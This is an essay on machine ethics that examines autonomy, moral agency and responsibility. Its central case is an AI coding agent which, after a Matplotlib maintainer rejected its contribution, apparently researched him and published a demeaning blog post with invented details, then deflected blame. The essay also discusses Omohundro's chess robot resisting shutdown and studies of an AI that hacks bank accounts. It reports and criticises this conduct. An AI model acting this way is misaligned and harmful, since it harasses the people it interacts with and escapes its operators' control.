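# Can machines act ethically? Critiques of autonomy, morality and responsibility in AI ethics

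## What would it mean for a machine to act ethically?

Machine ethics is the project of building machines whose own decisions follow moral standards. It differs from ethics for the people who make and use machines, which covers questions such as whether a company should sell a face-recognition system at all. Machine ethics takes much of its vocabulary from moral philosophy, where the meanings of "autonomy", "morality" and "responsibility" were disputed long before anyone applied the words to software. Some critics hold that these concepts do not fit machines, and others think they are flawed even when applied to people.

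### The Matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The library is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review the changes that outsiders propose. AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions, so Matplotlib had begun to require that any new code have a human behind it who could show that they understood it. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), Shambaugh rejected a proposal from an account named crabby-rathbun on 11 February 2026. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent, which is a language model with access to tools that can carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. It ran on OpenClaw, free software for setting up such agents.

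The same day, a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" appeared on the agent's blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on the affair, Shambaugh (2026) says that the agent had searched his past contributions for material to make him look like a hypocrite. It attributed the refusal to insecurity, called it discrimination, and included invented details. In his second post, Shambaugh explains that, besides the rule about humans, the refusal was based on his having written up the task as an exercise for beginners. He adds that the maintainers later judged the speed gain too fragile to be worth having anyway. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

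The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In an account reproduced in Shambaugh's fourth post, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about the work, and had switched it between models from several companies. They supervised it only through replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The Decoder reports the same denial, and an apology. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator replied "you should act more professional" and left it running until six days after the attack.

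OpenClaw agents have a personality file, SOUL.md, which the model reads at the start of each session and can rewrite. Rathbun's version included "Your a scientific programming God!", "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". The operator does not know when "Don't stand down" was added, so it is unclear whether a person or the model wrote it.

Outsiders can confirm little of this. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. In favour of autonomy, Shambaugh's third post shows that the account was active for 59 hours straight, with the attack coming eight hours in. The research and writing were also faster than a person could manage. But the operator could have sent instructions at any moment, and the published personality file may be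 a fabrication. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and notes how much activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, came from people posing as agents. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator has deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, so better evidence will probably never emerge. Shambaugh's odds are one victim's estimate, but they seem reasonable, and the autonomous version is also the philosophically interesting one.

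### Four questions about one blog post

Asking whether an agent behaved unethically raises at least four questions: did the agent act, was the act wrong, did it act for reasons, and can anyone rightly blame it?

Everyone who tells the story says the agent searched, wrote and published, but these verbs don't establish that it acted. In software engineering, an agent is roughly any program that pursues a task without a person steering each step. By that minimal definition, Rathbun acted if the version Shambaugh considers most likely is true, and was closer to an instrument if the operator typed the order. Many philosophers think an action requires more, such as an intention behind it.

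Whether the act was wrong seems easier to answer, since nobody should publish invented and demeaning claims about a volunteer for applying his project's rules. But the word "wrong" doesn't seem to apply to things that do not act. A falling roof tile can injure people without wronging them. If Rathbun was more like the tile, the harm to Shambaugh is the same, but any wrong was done by the operator, who let a program publish whatever it produced without reading it first.

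The post is full of reasons, which makes it easy to misread. A language model might produce a paragraph about prejudice because such paragraphs tend to follow rejections in the text it learned from. Or something in its processing might have represented the refusal as unfair, and that representation might have led to the publication. Unfairness would have been a reason *for which* it acted only in the second case. The ability to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act accordingly is called reasons-responsiveness. One could test for it by varying the facts, for example by having Shambaugh turn the code down for a plain bug and seeing whether the attack still appeared, but nobody ran such a test.

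Blame requires more than acting wrongly for a reason. A four-year-old who bites a playmate does something wrong and may well have a reason, but adults do not blame her as they would blame each other. In Rathbun's case, the agent itself argued about blame. In a comment posted from its account, which Shambaugh quotes, it claimed that the operator bears less responsibility because the guidance came only after the attack, and that an agent, unlike an employee, can only work within the parameters it has. Together, those claims leave nobody to blame. Shambaugh rightly finds the comment confused, since an operator can switch an agent off, as this one eventually did. But serious people also worry that nobody is to blame. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) treat the case as one in which the agent was the only actor anyone could identify. Philosophers speak of a responsibility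 gap when a harm seems to call for someone responsible and nobody meets the conditions. An anonymous operator does not by itself create such a gap, since someone may be fully responsible without anyone knowing their name.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The best-known attempt to organize such questions is a classification that the philosopher James Moor first published in 2006. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sorts agents by the role ethics plays in what they do.

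An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose operation has good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Moor's examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent*, such as a cash machine that pays out the right sum, has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting, and a hypothetical system that distributes aid after a hurricane. A *full ethical agent* makes such judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning mental states that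 are about something. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

There are unethical counterparts. A computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam is, for Moor, an implicit *un*ethical agent.

Moor thinks machine ethics should aim for explicit agents, which act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. An implicit agent such as the cash machine gives honest change, but honesty plays no part in how it works. Moor considers full agents too much to hope for, at least for now, and in 2009 he still thought explicit agents were futuristic. The roboticist Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, later judged that researchers had achieved explicit agents, but that a "huge gulf" remained between these and full agents.

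It matters whether an explicit agent must act "from" principles or only as if it had them. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the same article, describes an explicit agent as one that has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them, and allows that it may differ from an implicit agent only in degree. The 2009 summary drops the "as if". If acting as if it had principles is enough, a chatbot that weighs considerations and justifies its answer on request may already qualify. But if the principles must guide what it does, a fluent justification is only weak evidence that they do.

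Moor's test of competence still relies on justifications. Since people disagree about ethics, he would ask the robot for its reasons and count it competent in an area if its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. Rathbun's post persuaded many commenters, which shows the danger of this test. Moor could fairly reply that he means a comparison with good judges over many decisions, not the reactions of online commenters. In that case, the examiners would have to check the facts behind each justification, which few readers of the post did.

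Rathbun is hard to place in Moor's scheme. It certainly had an ethical impact, and it also applied moral vocabulary to a particular case, though badly. Moor's explicit agents make "sensitive determinations", but he does not say how good these must be. Rathbun was therefore either not an explicit agent or an explicit unethical one.

### Agents, competent systems and patients

Moor's top category combines several properties that can occur separately. A *moral agent*, in the strict sense, can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. *Moral competence* requires only producing good moral judgements or conduct for the relevant reasons, whether or not blame makes sense. Moor's aid-distribution system might be morally competent without being a moral agent. If it went wrong, he says, people could call it causally responsible and repair it. He also denies that competence requires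 consciousness, since a chess program plays well without it. Some of his opponents think morality differs from chess in this respect, and that moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience.

A *moral patient* is a being to whom others owe moral concern. Vincent Müller's entry on AI ethics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of simple animals that can feel pain but cannot make justified choices, which makes them patients but not agents. Philosophers normally assume that every agent is also a patient, but for machines that assumption needs an argument. Rathbun's complaint of discrimination implies that it is a patient, because it presupposes that Matplotlib could wrong it. One can reject that claim and still hold that Rathbun wronged Shambaugh. Someone could also believe that some future machine will suffer but doubt that it will ever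 deserve blame.

The phrase "artificial moral agent" is used in two senses. In the stronger sense, it means a machine with responsibilities, and usually rights. In the weaker sense, borrowed from software engineering, it means a program that makes morally relevant decisions without an operator. Under this definition, questions of responsibility and rights do not arise. People using different senses can therefore disagree about whether artificial moral agents exist even when they agree about every existing machine.

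### Does "machine ethics" name one thing?

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that machines can act ethically. In a weak sense, a machine "has an ethics" when it behaves acceptably. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, two founders of machine ethics, defined the field in 2007 as ensuring that machines' behaviour towards users is ethically acceptable, which, Müller remarks in his encyclopedia entry, might include mere product safety. A toaster that switches itself off would meet this standard, but hardly anyone would say that it has an ethics, since it does not reflect and arguably does not even act. If the field instead studies artificial moral agents in the demanding sense, it may be studying something that does not currently exist. Müller also suspects that machine ethics rests on a bad inference from "machines act in ethically relevant ways" to "we need an ethics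 for machines". He does not discuss machine ethics separately in the chapter.

Moor's category of explicit agents is an attempt to find a position between the two bars. Whether that position is tenable depends on the "as if". If it is enough to behave as though one had principles, an explicit agent is closer to a toaster, though far more capable. If the principles must really guide the conduct, someone has to explain what "really" means without requiring free will and the other properties of full agents. Reasons-responsiveness looks like a candidate, because it comes in degrees and does not obviously require that anyone deserve blame. Müller's doubt is therefore a better reason to define terms than to give up on the subject. He also wrote "currently" in 2020, before chatbots that discuss moral problems at length came into wide use.

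### Four ways to criticise a concept

Müller's doubt combines two complaints, that the term's meaning shifts and that in one of its meanings it applies to nothing. Critics of autonomy, morality and responsibility make both complaints and two others. These complaints require different evidence and different remedies.

A concept may be *ambiguous*, as autonomy is in this argument: Rathbun was autonomous; autonomous beings answer for what they do; so Rathbun answers for the post. The first premise is about operational autonomy, a machine's ability to work for some time without a human operator. The second is about self-government, acting on principles or ends that are one's own. Both premises may be true, but the conclusion does not follow. Using a different word for each sense avoids this mistake.

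A concept may be *inconsistent*, so that nothing could meet all its conditions at once. Suppose a customer wants a machine that always obeys its owner and never does wrong. If the owner orders something wrong, no machine can do both. Asimov based many of his plots on conflicts between his laws of robotics. Clarifying what the terms mean does not remove the conflict, so one of the conditions has to be dropped.

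A concept may be coherent but *empty*, meaning that nothing satisfies it. Müller says that the concept of an artificial moral agent, in the demanding sense, is empty at present. A critic who says that no machine could ever qualify has much more to prove.

Another objection is that using the concept may *do harm*. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the bioethicist Adam Schiavi makes this charge about personhood for AI. He fears "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by pointing at the bot. There is a trace of this in the operator's statement, "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided", since the operator had sent the agent messages like "respond how you want". The statement may be sincere, but it attributes the decision to the agent rather than to the person who had declined to make it. Schiavi would instead have a named human authorise what an agent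 may do and answer for the agent even when it exceeds that authority. His objection is about consequences and does not show that the concept is false of machines, since a true description can still help people escape blame.

Any of these criticisms may apply only to machines or to people as well, and critics do not always notice which. One way to check is to replace the machine with a person and see whether the premises still hold. Someone might argue that Rathbun deserves no blame because its conduct came from its training, personality file and circumstances, none of which it chose. But nobody chose their genes or upbringing either, so if the argument works, it casts doubt on whether anyone has *basic desert*, which means deserving blame just for having done the act. Schiavi's point that an agent cannot truly bear a sanction does not extend to people, because they plainly can. Moor's scheme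 does raise a problem for people, since it requires full ethical agents to have free will. If nobody has free will, even his standard example, the normal adult human, does not qualify.

Whether a critique applies only to machines or also to people matters for policy. If it applies only to machines, it can support a rule that treats them differently from humans, such as Matplotlib's demand for a human behind each contribution. Otherwise it can't justify the rule on its own, and anyone relying on it needs another reason to require a human. Shambaugh has a reason that doesn't depend on a theory of what anyone deserves. A beginner who gets a review learns something and may stay with the project, and he thinks that effort is wasted on an agent that will soon be gone.

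## What do people mean when they call a machine autonomous?

MJ Rathbun seems to have had a lot of operational autonomy, which an engineer can measure, for instance by timing how long a machine runs unattended. Operational autonomy doesn't require self-government, but people use the word "autonomy" for both, and several critics think this is harmful.

### Automatic and autonomous

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, ask what makes only some computer programs autonomous, since every program is automatic in that it carries out a task people hand over to it. Running without intervention isn't enough, because a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers does that, and calling it autonomous would be odd.

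Johnson and Verdicchio call an artefact autonomous when its course of action takes shape at run time (while the program is running), in response to its surroundings and without a person stepping in. The programmer of a program that prints prime numbers settles every step while writing the code. But if a program buys shares in whichever company scores best on certain criteria, the programmer chooses only the criteria, and the purchase depends on market data that arrive at run time.

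This kind of autonomy comes in degrees. Suppose two companies tie for best. A version of the program that asks its user to choose is less autonomous than one that takes the first in alphabetical order or tosses a virtual coin. Sensors can also make a machine more autonomous. A garden sprinkler on a timer needs its owner to switch it off after heavy rain, but one that measures soil moisture does not. A watering robot on wheels that tours all the gardens in the area would be more autonomous still.

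The owners of an autonomous robot often can't say where it is. Johnson and Verdicchio think this sort of unpredictability frightens people, and that it arises because the owners don't know what input the robot has received. They also think the unpredictability has limits. A robot vacuum cleaner may take any path across the floor, but it won't climb the walls. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot picked up racial slurs from users, but it didn't learn new kinds of action, such as accessing online banking.

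Those limits have loosened considerably since 2017. Johnson and Verdicchio rely on them to argue that fear of uncontrollable machines is misdirected, because a chess robot can't kill anyone unless somebody has given it the mechanical parts and software to do so. Today's agents come with general-purpose tools, such as a web browser and permission to publish. If the account Shambaugh considers most likely is right, the tools Rathbun had for fixing bugs and blogging were also enough for an attack that nobody had ordered. An agent's tools still limit what it can do, but they allow so much that knowing the limits hardly helps anyone predict its behavior. Johnson and Verdicchio are still right that a person chose the tools.

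### What the word suggests

According to Johnson and Verdicchio, the engineers' use of the word causes trouble because people know autonomy first as something human. They associate it with freedom and with the capacity that makes people moral beings, which in Kant's account is the capacity to follow a law because one has a conception of it. A leaf that turns towards the sun follows a law without having any conception of it. Someone who knows little about computers therefore hears "autonomous machine" and imagines a thing with free will and interests of its own, which programming could not keep in check.

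This is plausible, though they offer no survey of what people imagine. They also criticise specialists who get caught up in the metaphor, such as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who wrote that a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged out of a "drive for self-protection". They object that this treats the robot like an animal, and say that something like self-protection would at most be computation that people had put there.

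That seems unfair to Omohundro. His robot resists being switched off because it couldn't then win at chess, and nothing in its goal counts against hurting people. The argument requires only operational autonomy, meaning that the system pursues a goal and chooses its own means, and not free will. Someone can therefore distinguish the two meanings of "autonomous" and still worry about the chess robot.

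Johnson and Verdicchio's other complaint, about what they call *sociotechnical blindness*, holds up better. This is blindness to the people involved in an AI system and the decisions they make. The two define an AI system as an artefact together with the people who build, launch and monitor it and the institutions that give its behaviour a meaning. Software on a military drone may select the targets, but people decide whether to launch the drone and when to call it back, and a strike is an act of war only because governments treat it as one. Even with a thermostat, somebody decided where to put it and somebody sets the temperature. Leaving these people out of the description makes the machine look less predictable than it is, and makes its accidents look like nobody's doing. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore reject the idea of a responsibility gap.

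Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, similarly argues that talk of AI as an independent agent diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy it for their own purposes. According to Rehak, engineers fixed both the goal and the means of conveyor belts and early robot assembly lines. They then used "autonomous" to describe machines that had more flexibility in the means but whose goal was still set from outside.

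### Two scales

The autonomy scales now used for AI agents borrow from scales for automated driving. SAE International, a body that sets engineering standards, sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. At Level 4, it does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within a particular area, without needing anyone in the car to take over. At Level 5, it can do this without being limited to those conditions.

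SAE's levels of driving automation cover manoeuvring in traffic and controlling the vehicle, but not deciding whether, when and where to go. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) repeats an old quip that a truly autonomous car, told to drive its owner to work, would go to the beach instead. SAE says in its standard that even the most advanced driving systems "are not self-governing", because they obey users' commands. One of the people behind the standard told SAE Update (2022) that it had deprecated the term "autonomous" from the start.

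Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the levels to AI agents in general. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, usually from a "principal", the person or people the system works for. At A.0 the system can do only what the principal dictates. At A.2 it handles a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over, and at A.3 it does most things alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 and a Waymo driverless car at A.4. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system is contained, limited and robustly aligned with what people want.

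*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do. In its example, a user asks an agent for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy, and the agent has the same model and tools at every level. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help such as search suggestions. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives feedback and preferences while the agent does the work. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, who hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs permission for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

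Since only the user's role changes in the example, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make independently of the agent's capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but has only a calculator as a tool has high autonomy and low agency.

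One proposed test of autonomy does not separate it well from capability. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with more and more help until it passes some threshold, and its autonomy level depends on how much help it needed. But an agent might fail alone because its developers built it to wait for approval, or because it isn't very good at the tasks. The test can give both kinds of agent the same level, so it still measures capability.

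Neither scale measures self-government, and a better test would not change that, because both are about how much other people intervene, while self-government is about whose principles or ends a being acts on. The two can vary independently. A courier who smuggles parcels across a continent for a boss she is terrified of may go unsupervised for weeks and choose her own route. She would score near the top of both scales, though she is not acting on ends of her own. A judge who consults colleagues before every ruling, but then rules by principles she has thought through, would score lower even though she governs herself much better.

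Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme has four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its environment), generality and goal complexity. Goal complexity comes closer to the subject than their autonomy dimension does, because at its top level an agent can generate its own goals "in an unbounded way". But a program that assembled goals from a random list of verbs and nouns would also generate any number of them, without having a goal of its own.

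### A thermostat, a taxi and a coding agent

It helps to split "autonomous" into four abilities and rate some machines on each. The coding agent rated here is one like Rathbun, with loose instructions.

| | Runs unattended | Chooses means | Sets goals | Can reject a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for months | Barely: heating on or off | No | No |
| Driverless taxi | Yes, within its conditions, with occasional remote help | Yes: route, speed, manoeuvres | Subgoals only | No, though it may decline a trip it can't make |
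| Coding agent | Yes, for hours or days | Yes, very widely | Subgoals, and whole tasks if the brief is loose | It can refuse, but that may not amount to rejecting a goal |

A thermostat barely meets Johnson and Verdicchio's definition, because it responds to the temperature at run time without further human input. Its ratings on the two scales are very different. It belongs at A.1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it performs a single automated task. Feng and colleagues did not design their scale for thermostats, but on it someone who sets the dial to 20 degrees and walks away looks like an observer, at level 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale measures how much of the work a system can take over, while Feng and colleagues' measures how little the user does. A regulator who read "high autonomy" on a label would need to know which of these it meant.

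The taxi makes complex choices about means, trading safety against speed and comfort and replanning when a road is blocked. SAE even allows that some systems may select the destination, but "in accordance with purposes defined by the user". An empty taxi does something like this when it drives to where it expects passengers, for a purpose the company set. In rating Waymo, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the remote staff who help when the car gets into difficulty. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here means the passenger. Help from the remote staff would therefore not lower the car's level on their scale, even though the scale is meant to measure human involvement.

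Rathbun apparently decided for itself which bugs to work on, so it was setting goals within a loose brief. If it attacked Shambaugh without instruction, it also took up a goal that nobody had given it. That wouldn't be enough to make the goal its own, for the same reason that the random list of verbs and nouns wasn't enough.

The last column is the hardest to fill in. Language models refuse some requests, such as requests to write malicious software. A refusal might show that the agent has a principle and judged the request by it. Or it might show only that the developers ranked one instruction above another, which would make the agent like a lift that won't move when it is overloaded. A single refusal looks the same either way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave their A.3 rating to a model from 2024, and agents now work alone for much longer, but that progress belongs in the first two or three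 columns. We could extend an agent's running time from an hour to a year without learning whether it can reject a goal.

### Would "independent" be better?

*Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (University of Cape Town, 2025) argues that people should call machines independent rather than autonomous, because "independent" carries less moral weight. According to the essay, autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and genuine free will, which humans have but robots and AI lack because programming and external inputs determine what they do. For example, a care robot can remind elderly people to take their medicine but can't consider whether reminding them is the right thing to do. The essay warns that people who call machines autonomous may stop taking responsibility for what the machines do, in hospitals or in war.

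The premise about programming has the same problem as excusing Rathbun because of its training, because people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. The argument needs another difference between being programmed and being brought up. There may well be one, but the essay doesn't give one.

The recommendation could still be a good one, since choosing a clearer word doesn't require a theory of free will. But although "independent" avoids suggesting that the robot has a conscience, it makes the people involved harder to see. *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI* (Steen, Timan and colleagues, 2024) objects to pictures of shiny humanoid robots and free-floating electronic brains because they suggest that AI works independently of people. The care robot depends on people to prescribe the medicine, enter the times and notice when it breaks down.

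Rehak would say "automated driving" rather than "autonomous driving", which avoids both problems. But "automated" is broad enough to cover both a sprinkler on a timer and the robot that tours the neighbourhood. Fernández Llorca also points out that "automatic" can mean "self-acting", so anyone who objects to the "self" in autonomy has some reason to object to "automated" too. There may be no single adjective that works. A longer description, such as "drives within one city without anyone in the car ready to take over", is clumsy but unlikely to suggest that the car has free will.

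### Agency as a status

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, think the mistake is in the concept of agency as well as the vocabulary. AI researchers treat agency as something an individual system has, in larger or smaller amounts. Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that it is a status people confer on one another, and sometimes on things, when they deal with them. Whether something counts as an agent can therefore vary with the observer and the situation. Some languages, including Samoan, can grammatically mark the doer of an action, which gives anthropologists evidence of whom the speakers regard as an agent. Timaite and Castelle quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who concludes that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured".

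Timaite and Castelle describe agency along two lines. *Flexibility* is the ability to control one's behaviour, shape it to a purpose and anticipate how others will react. *Accountability* means being open to praise and blame, and having rights and duties that one can invoke to explain one's actions. They review six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six include control and purpose, but only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, has any element of accountability. They suggest that people who use present-day agents ask whether they would blame the agent when it fails, and whether they would give it a present and expect one back. If these questions sound absurd, Timaite and Castelle say, the system isn't yet an agent in the full social sense.

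Companies may want the public to see their products as agents, because an agent can take the blame for what it does and the company that sold it need not. Timaite and Castelle call this "agency washing". They worry that making AI agents legal persons would enable it, though they doubt that legislators or courts will grant them that status soon. They would rather have regulators license what an AI system may do, and note that California has both granted and revoked such permission for autonomous vehicles.

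These claims are hard to combine. If agency is simply a status that people confer, then a company that persuades everybody its product is an agent has made it one, and it is hard to see what is false about the advertising. Timaite and Castelle can call this washing only if the status can be undeserved. On their own account it can be, because an agent has to answer for its conduct. A product that nobody can question or punish to any effect does not deserve the status, even if everyone calls it an agent.

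This answer works only because part of agency is not conferred by others. Whether a taxi can anticipate that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb depends on the taxi, whatever bystanders think of it. Being answerable depends much more on social arrangements. Timaite and Castelle complain that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adopt AI researchers' definitions uncritically, and accountability is indeed missing from the four dimensions of their scheme. That is a reason to extend the scheme while still measuring how long a system can run alone.

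### Does autonomy shift blame?

These critics all assume that calling a machine autonomous, or an agent, shifts blame away from people. The best recent evidence on this comes from five experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). British and American participants, recruited online, read a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on measures including how much it had caused the loss and how much it was to blame.

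In the first experiment, with 50 people, a user asks the AI to make money and the AI decides by itself to do so by hacking. Participants blamed the AI (78) much more than the user (45). The second experiment divided about 160 people into three groups and varied who decided what.

| Who decided | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
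| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

When the AI chose the means, the blame largely shifted to it. Whether it also chose the goal made no significant difference. This is surprising if people understand "autonomy" as self-government, as Johnson and Verdicchio suppose, because the AI in the third version comes close to having a will of its own. It wants influence, works out that money would help and pursues it. Perhaps choosing to rob people was already bad enough that choosing the goal added little blame. But in these judgements, at least, people seem to have responded to who chose the method.

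But participants did not treat the AI as they would a person. In the third experiment, with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When the AI asked for money and a human decided to hack, participants rated the human's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25. An AI that made the same decision had received 74. When one party explicitly told the other to hack, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had.

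The experiments support one half of the critics' claim, that people blame a user less if they believe the machine chose the means. Whether the word "autonomous" produces that belief remains to be tested. Carro and Lagnado changed what happened in the story, and it is quite reasonable to blame a user less for a crime the user did not suggest. A direct test would keep the events fixed and change only the label, so that some people read about an "autonomous agent" and others about an "automated program".

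The fifth experiment comes closest to testing how the description of an AI affects people's judgements. The plot stayed much the same, but the story now split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the means, the user's score for causing the loss fell from 51 to 25, and for blame from 50 to 28. When the user had ordered the hacking, the split made little difference. The scores come from separate groups of people, and the longer story also gave more detail about what the software did, so the split may not explain all of the drop. The drop is still large, given that the new story is mostly a more technical description of the same crime.

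The fourth experiment matters most for the charge of agency washing because it added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, and when the AI chose the means, they rated the developer and the AI about equally. Mentioning the developer barely changed how they rated the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the user, even though in one version the user also left the system unsupervised.

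The AI did not shield the company from blame, at least when the story spelled out what the company had done wrong. This still fits what Johnson and Verdicchio say about blindness. The other four experiments left the developer out of the story and included no scale for blaming it. Leaving the company out of the account altogether may protect it better than calling its product autonomous.

### Can a technical term be harmless?

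Defenders of the engineers' vocabulary reply that every technical field borrows ordinary words, and they see no reason to treat "autonomous" differently. Physicists, for example, say that someone who stands holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, and this causes no confusion about whether porters should be paid.

Fernández Llorca's defence of the word is roughly that everyone can know "autonomous" refers to manoeuvring and control when applied to vehicles, since the strategic tasks always remain with the user. An autonomous car will therefore never drive to the beach when its owner has asked to go to work, so the quip is not a good objection to the word. He would keep "autonomous" for full automation, where it at least indicates a high level of automation, which "automated" does not.

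The reply works when specialists agree on a meaning and other people don't have to act on it, but neither is true of AI agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that the field still has no standard definition. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Lassiter and Bent also cite a study from this year, by Shome and colleagues, in which users were unsure what agents could do. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to type a request because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go. Loose definitions probably contributed to this confusion, though they may not be the main reason for it, since the products are also new and change quickly.

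Cars are a clearer case, because the person relying on the word may be the driver. Someone who believes that a Level 2 car is autonomous may stop watching the road, and critics have coined the term "autonowashing" for exaggerating what driving systems can do. The dangerous mistake is to overestimate the car's operational autonomy, which a driver can do without believing that the car has free will. Distinguishing operational autonomy from self-government therefore doesn't correct the mistake. Banning the word from the standard doesn't seem to correct it either, since SAE deprecated "autonomous" from the beginning and the public kept using it. A plain statement of who has to watch the road, and when, would probably help drivers more.

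## Could a machine govern itself in the way moral philosophy requires?

Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of self-government in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He describes autonomy as a will giving itself a law, and a law in his sense holds for every rational being, so autonomy is not the same as doing what one likes. Kant imagines a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because cheating them would be bad for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but the desire for profit governs him, and he would have reason to cheat if cheating paid. Kant calls this heteronomy, or rule by something else. The shopkeeper would be autonomous if he charged fairly on a principle he could will everyone to follow.

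### An argument that autonomous machines must be ethical

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that a machine that was autonomous in roughly Kant's sense would have to be ethical. If Kant is right, autonomy of this kind may be a reason to fear machines less.

Hooker calls behaviour an action if it can be explained both by its physical causes and by reasons for doing it. A mosquito's bite is not an action, because biology and chemistry provide the only reasonable explanation. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is an action, because it has a neurological explanation and there are also reasons for it: hiccups are annoying, and people say this works. A machine's behaviour can also meet this definition. Suppose a household robot leaves the dishes unwashed and explains that its mechanic found rust in its joints and told it to avoid water. If it can routinely give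 explanations like this, its owner can rationally treat it as an agent, even if it has no feelings and she could predict everything it does from its code.

The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Behaviour is action only if one can reasonably explain it by the agent's reasons for it.
2. Reasons can explain behaviour only if they are coherent, though they need not be good or convincing.
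3. Anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an act must take them to justify it for everybody to whom they apply.
4. Choosing an act for a reason therefore means choosing a policy for everyone who has that reason.
5. Unethical choices contradict themselves when one treats them as policies for everyone.
6. So no coherent reasons explain unethical behaviour, and it is not action.
7. A truly autonomous machine is one that acts, so what it does is ethical.

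Hooker supports the fifth step with several tests. One, the *generalization principle*, requires an agent's reasons to be consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Hooker applies it to a lie told for convenience, which a robot could also tell. Suppose a robot hasn't cleaned a dirty oven and plans to tell its owner that the oven is clean, because the owner's believing this would spare the robot the work. If every robot with those reasons told the same lie, owners would stop believing such reports and check the oven. The lie would no longer spare the robot any work, so the robot would have lost its reason for lying.

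A lie to protect a refugee passes the same test. Its purpose is to keep the authorities from learning where the refugee is, and it would still do that if everyone hiding a refugee lied and the authorities believed none of them.

Another test, the *principle of autonomy*, forbids plans that the agent must rationally believe to be inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan. Hooker points out that plans have conditions. A woman walking to a bus stop plans to cross the road *if* no car is coming, so a stranger who drags her out of the path of a car she hasn't seen does not violate her autonomy. Murder violates autonomy because it is inconsistent with every plan the victim has. Hooker extends this protection to machines, so an owner could not ethically throw out an autonomous household robot just because she wanted a new one.

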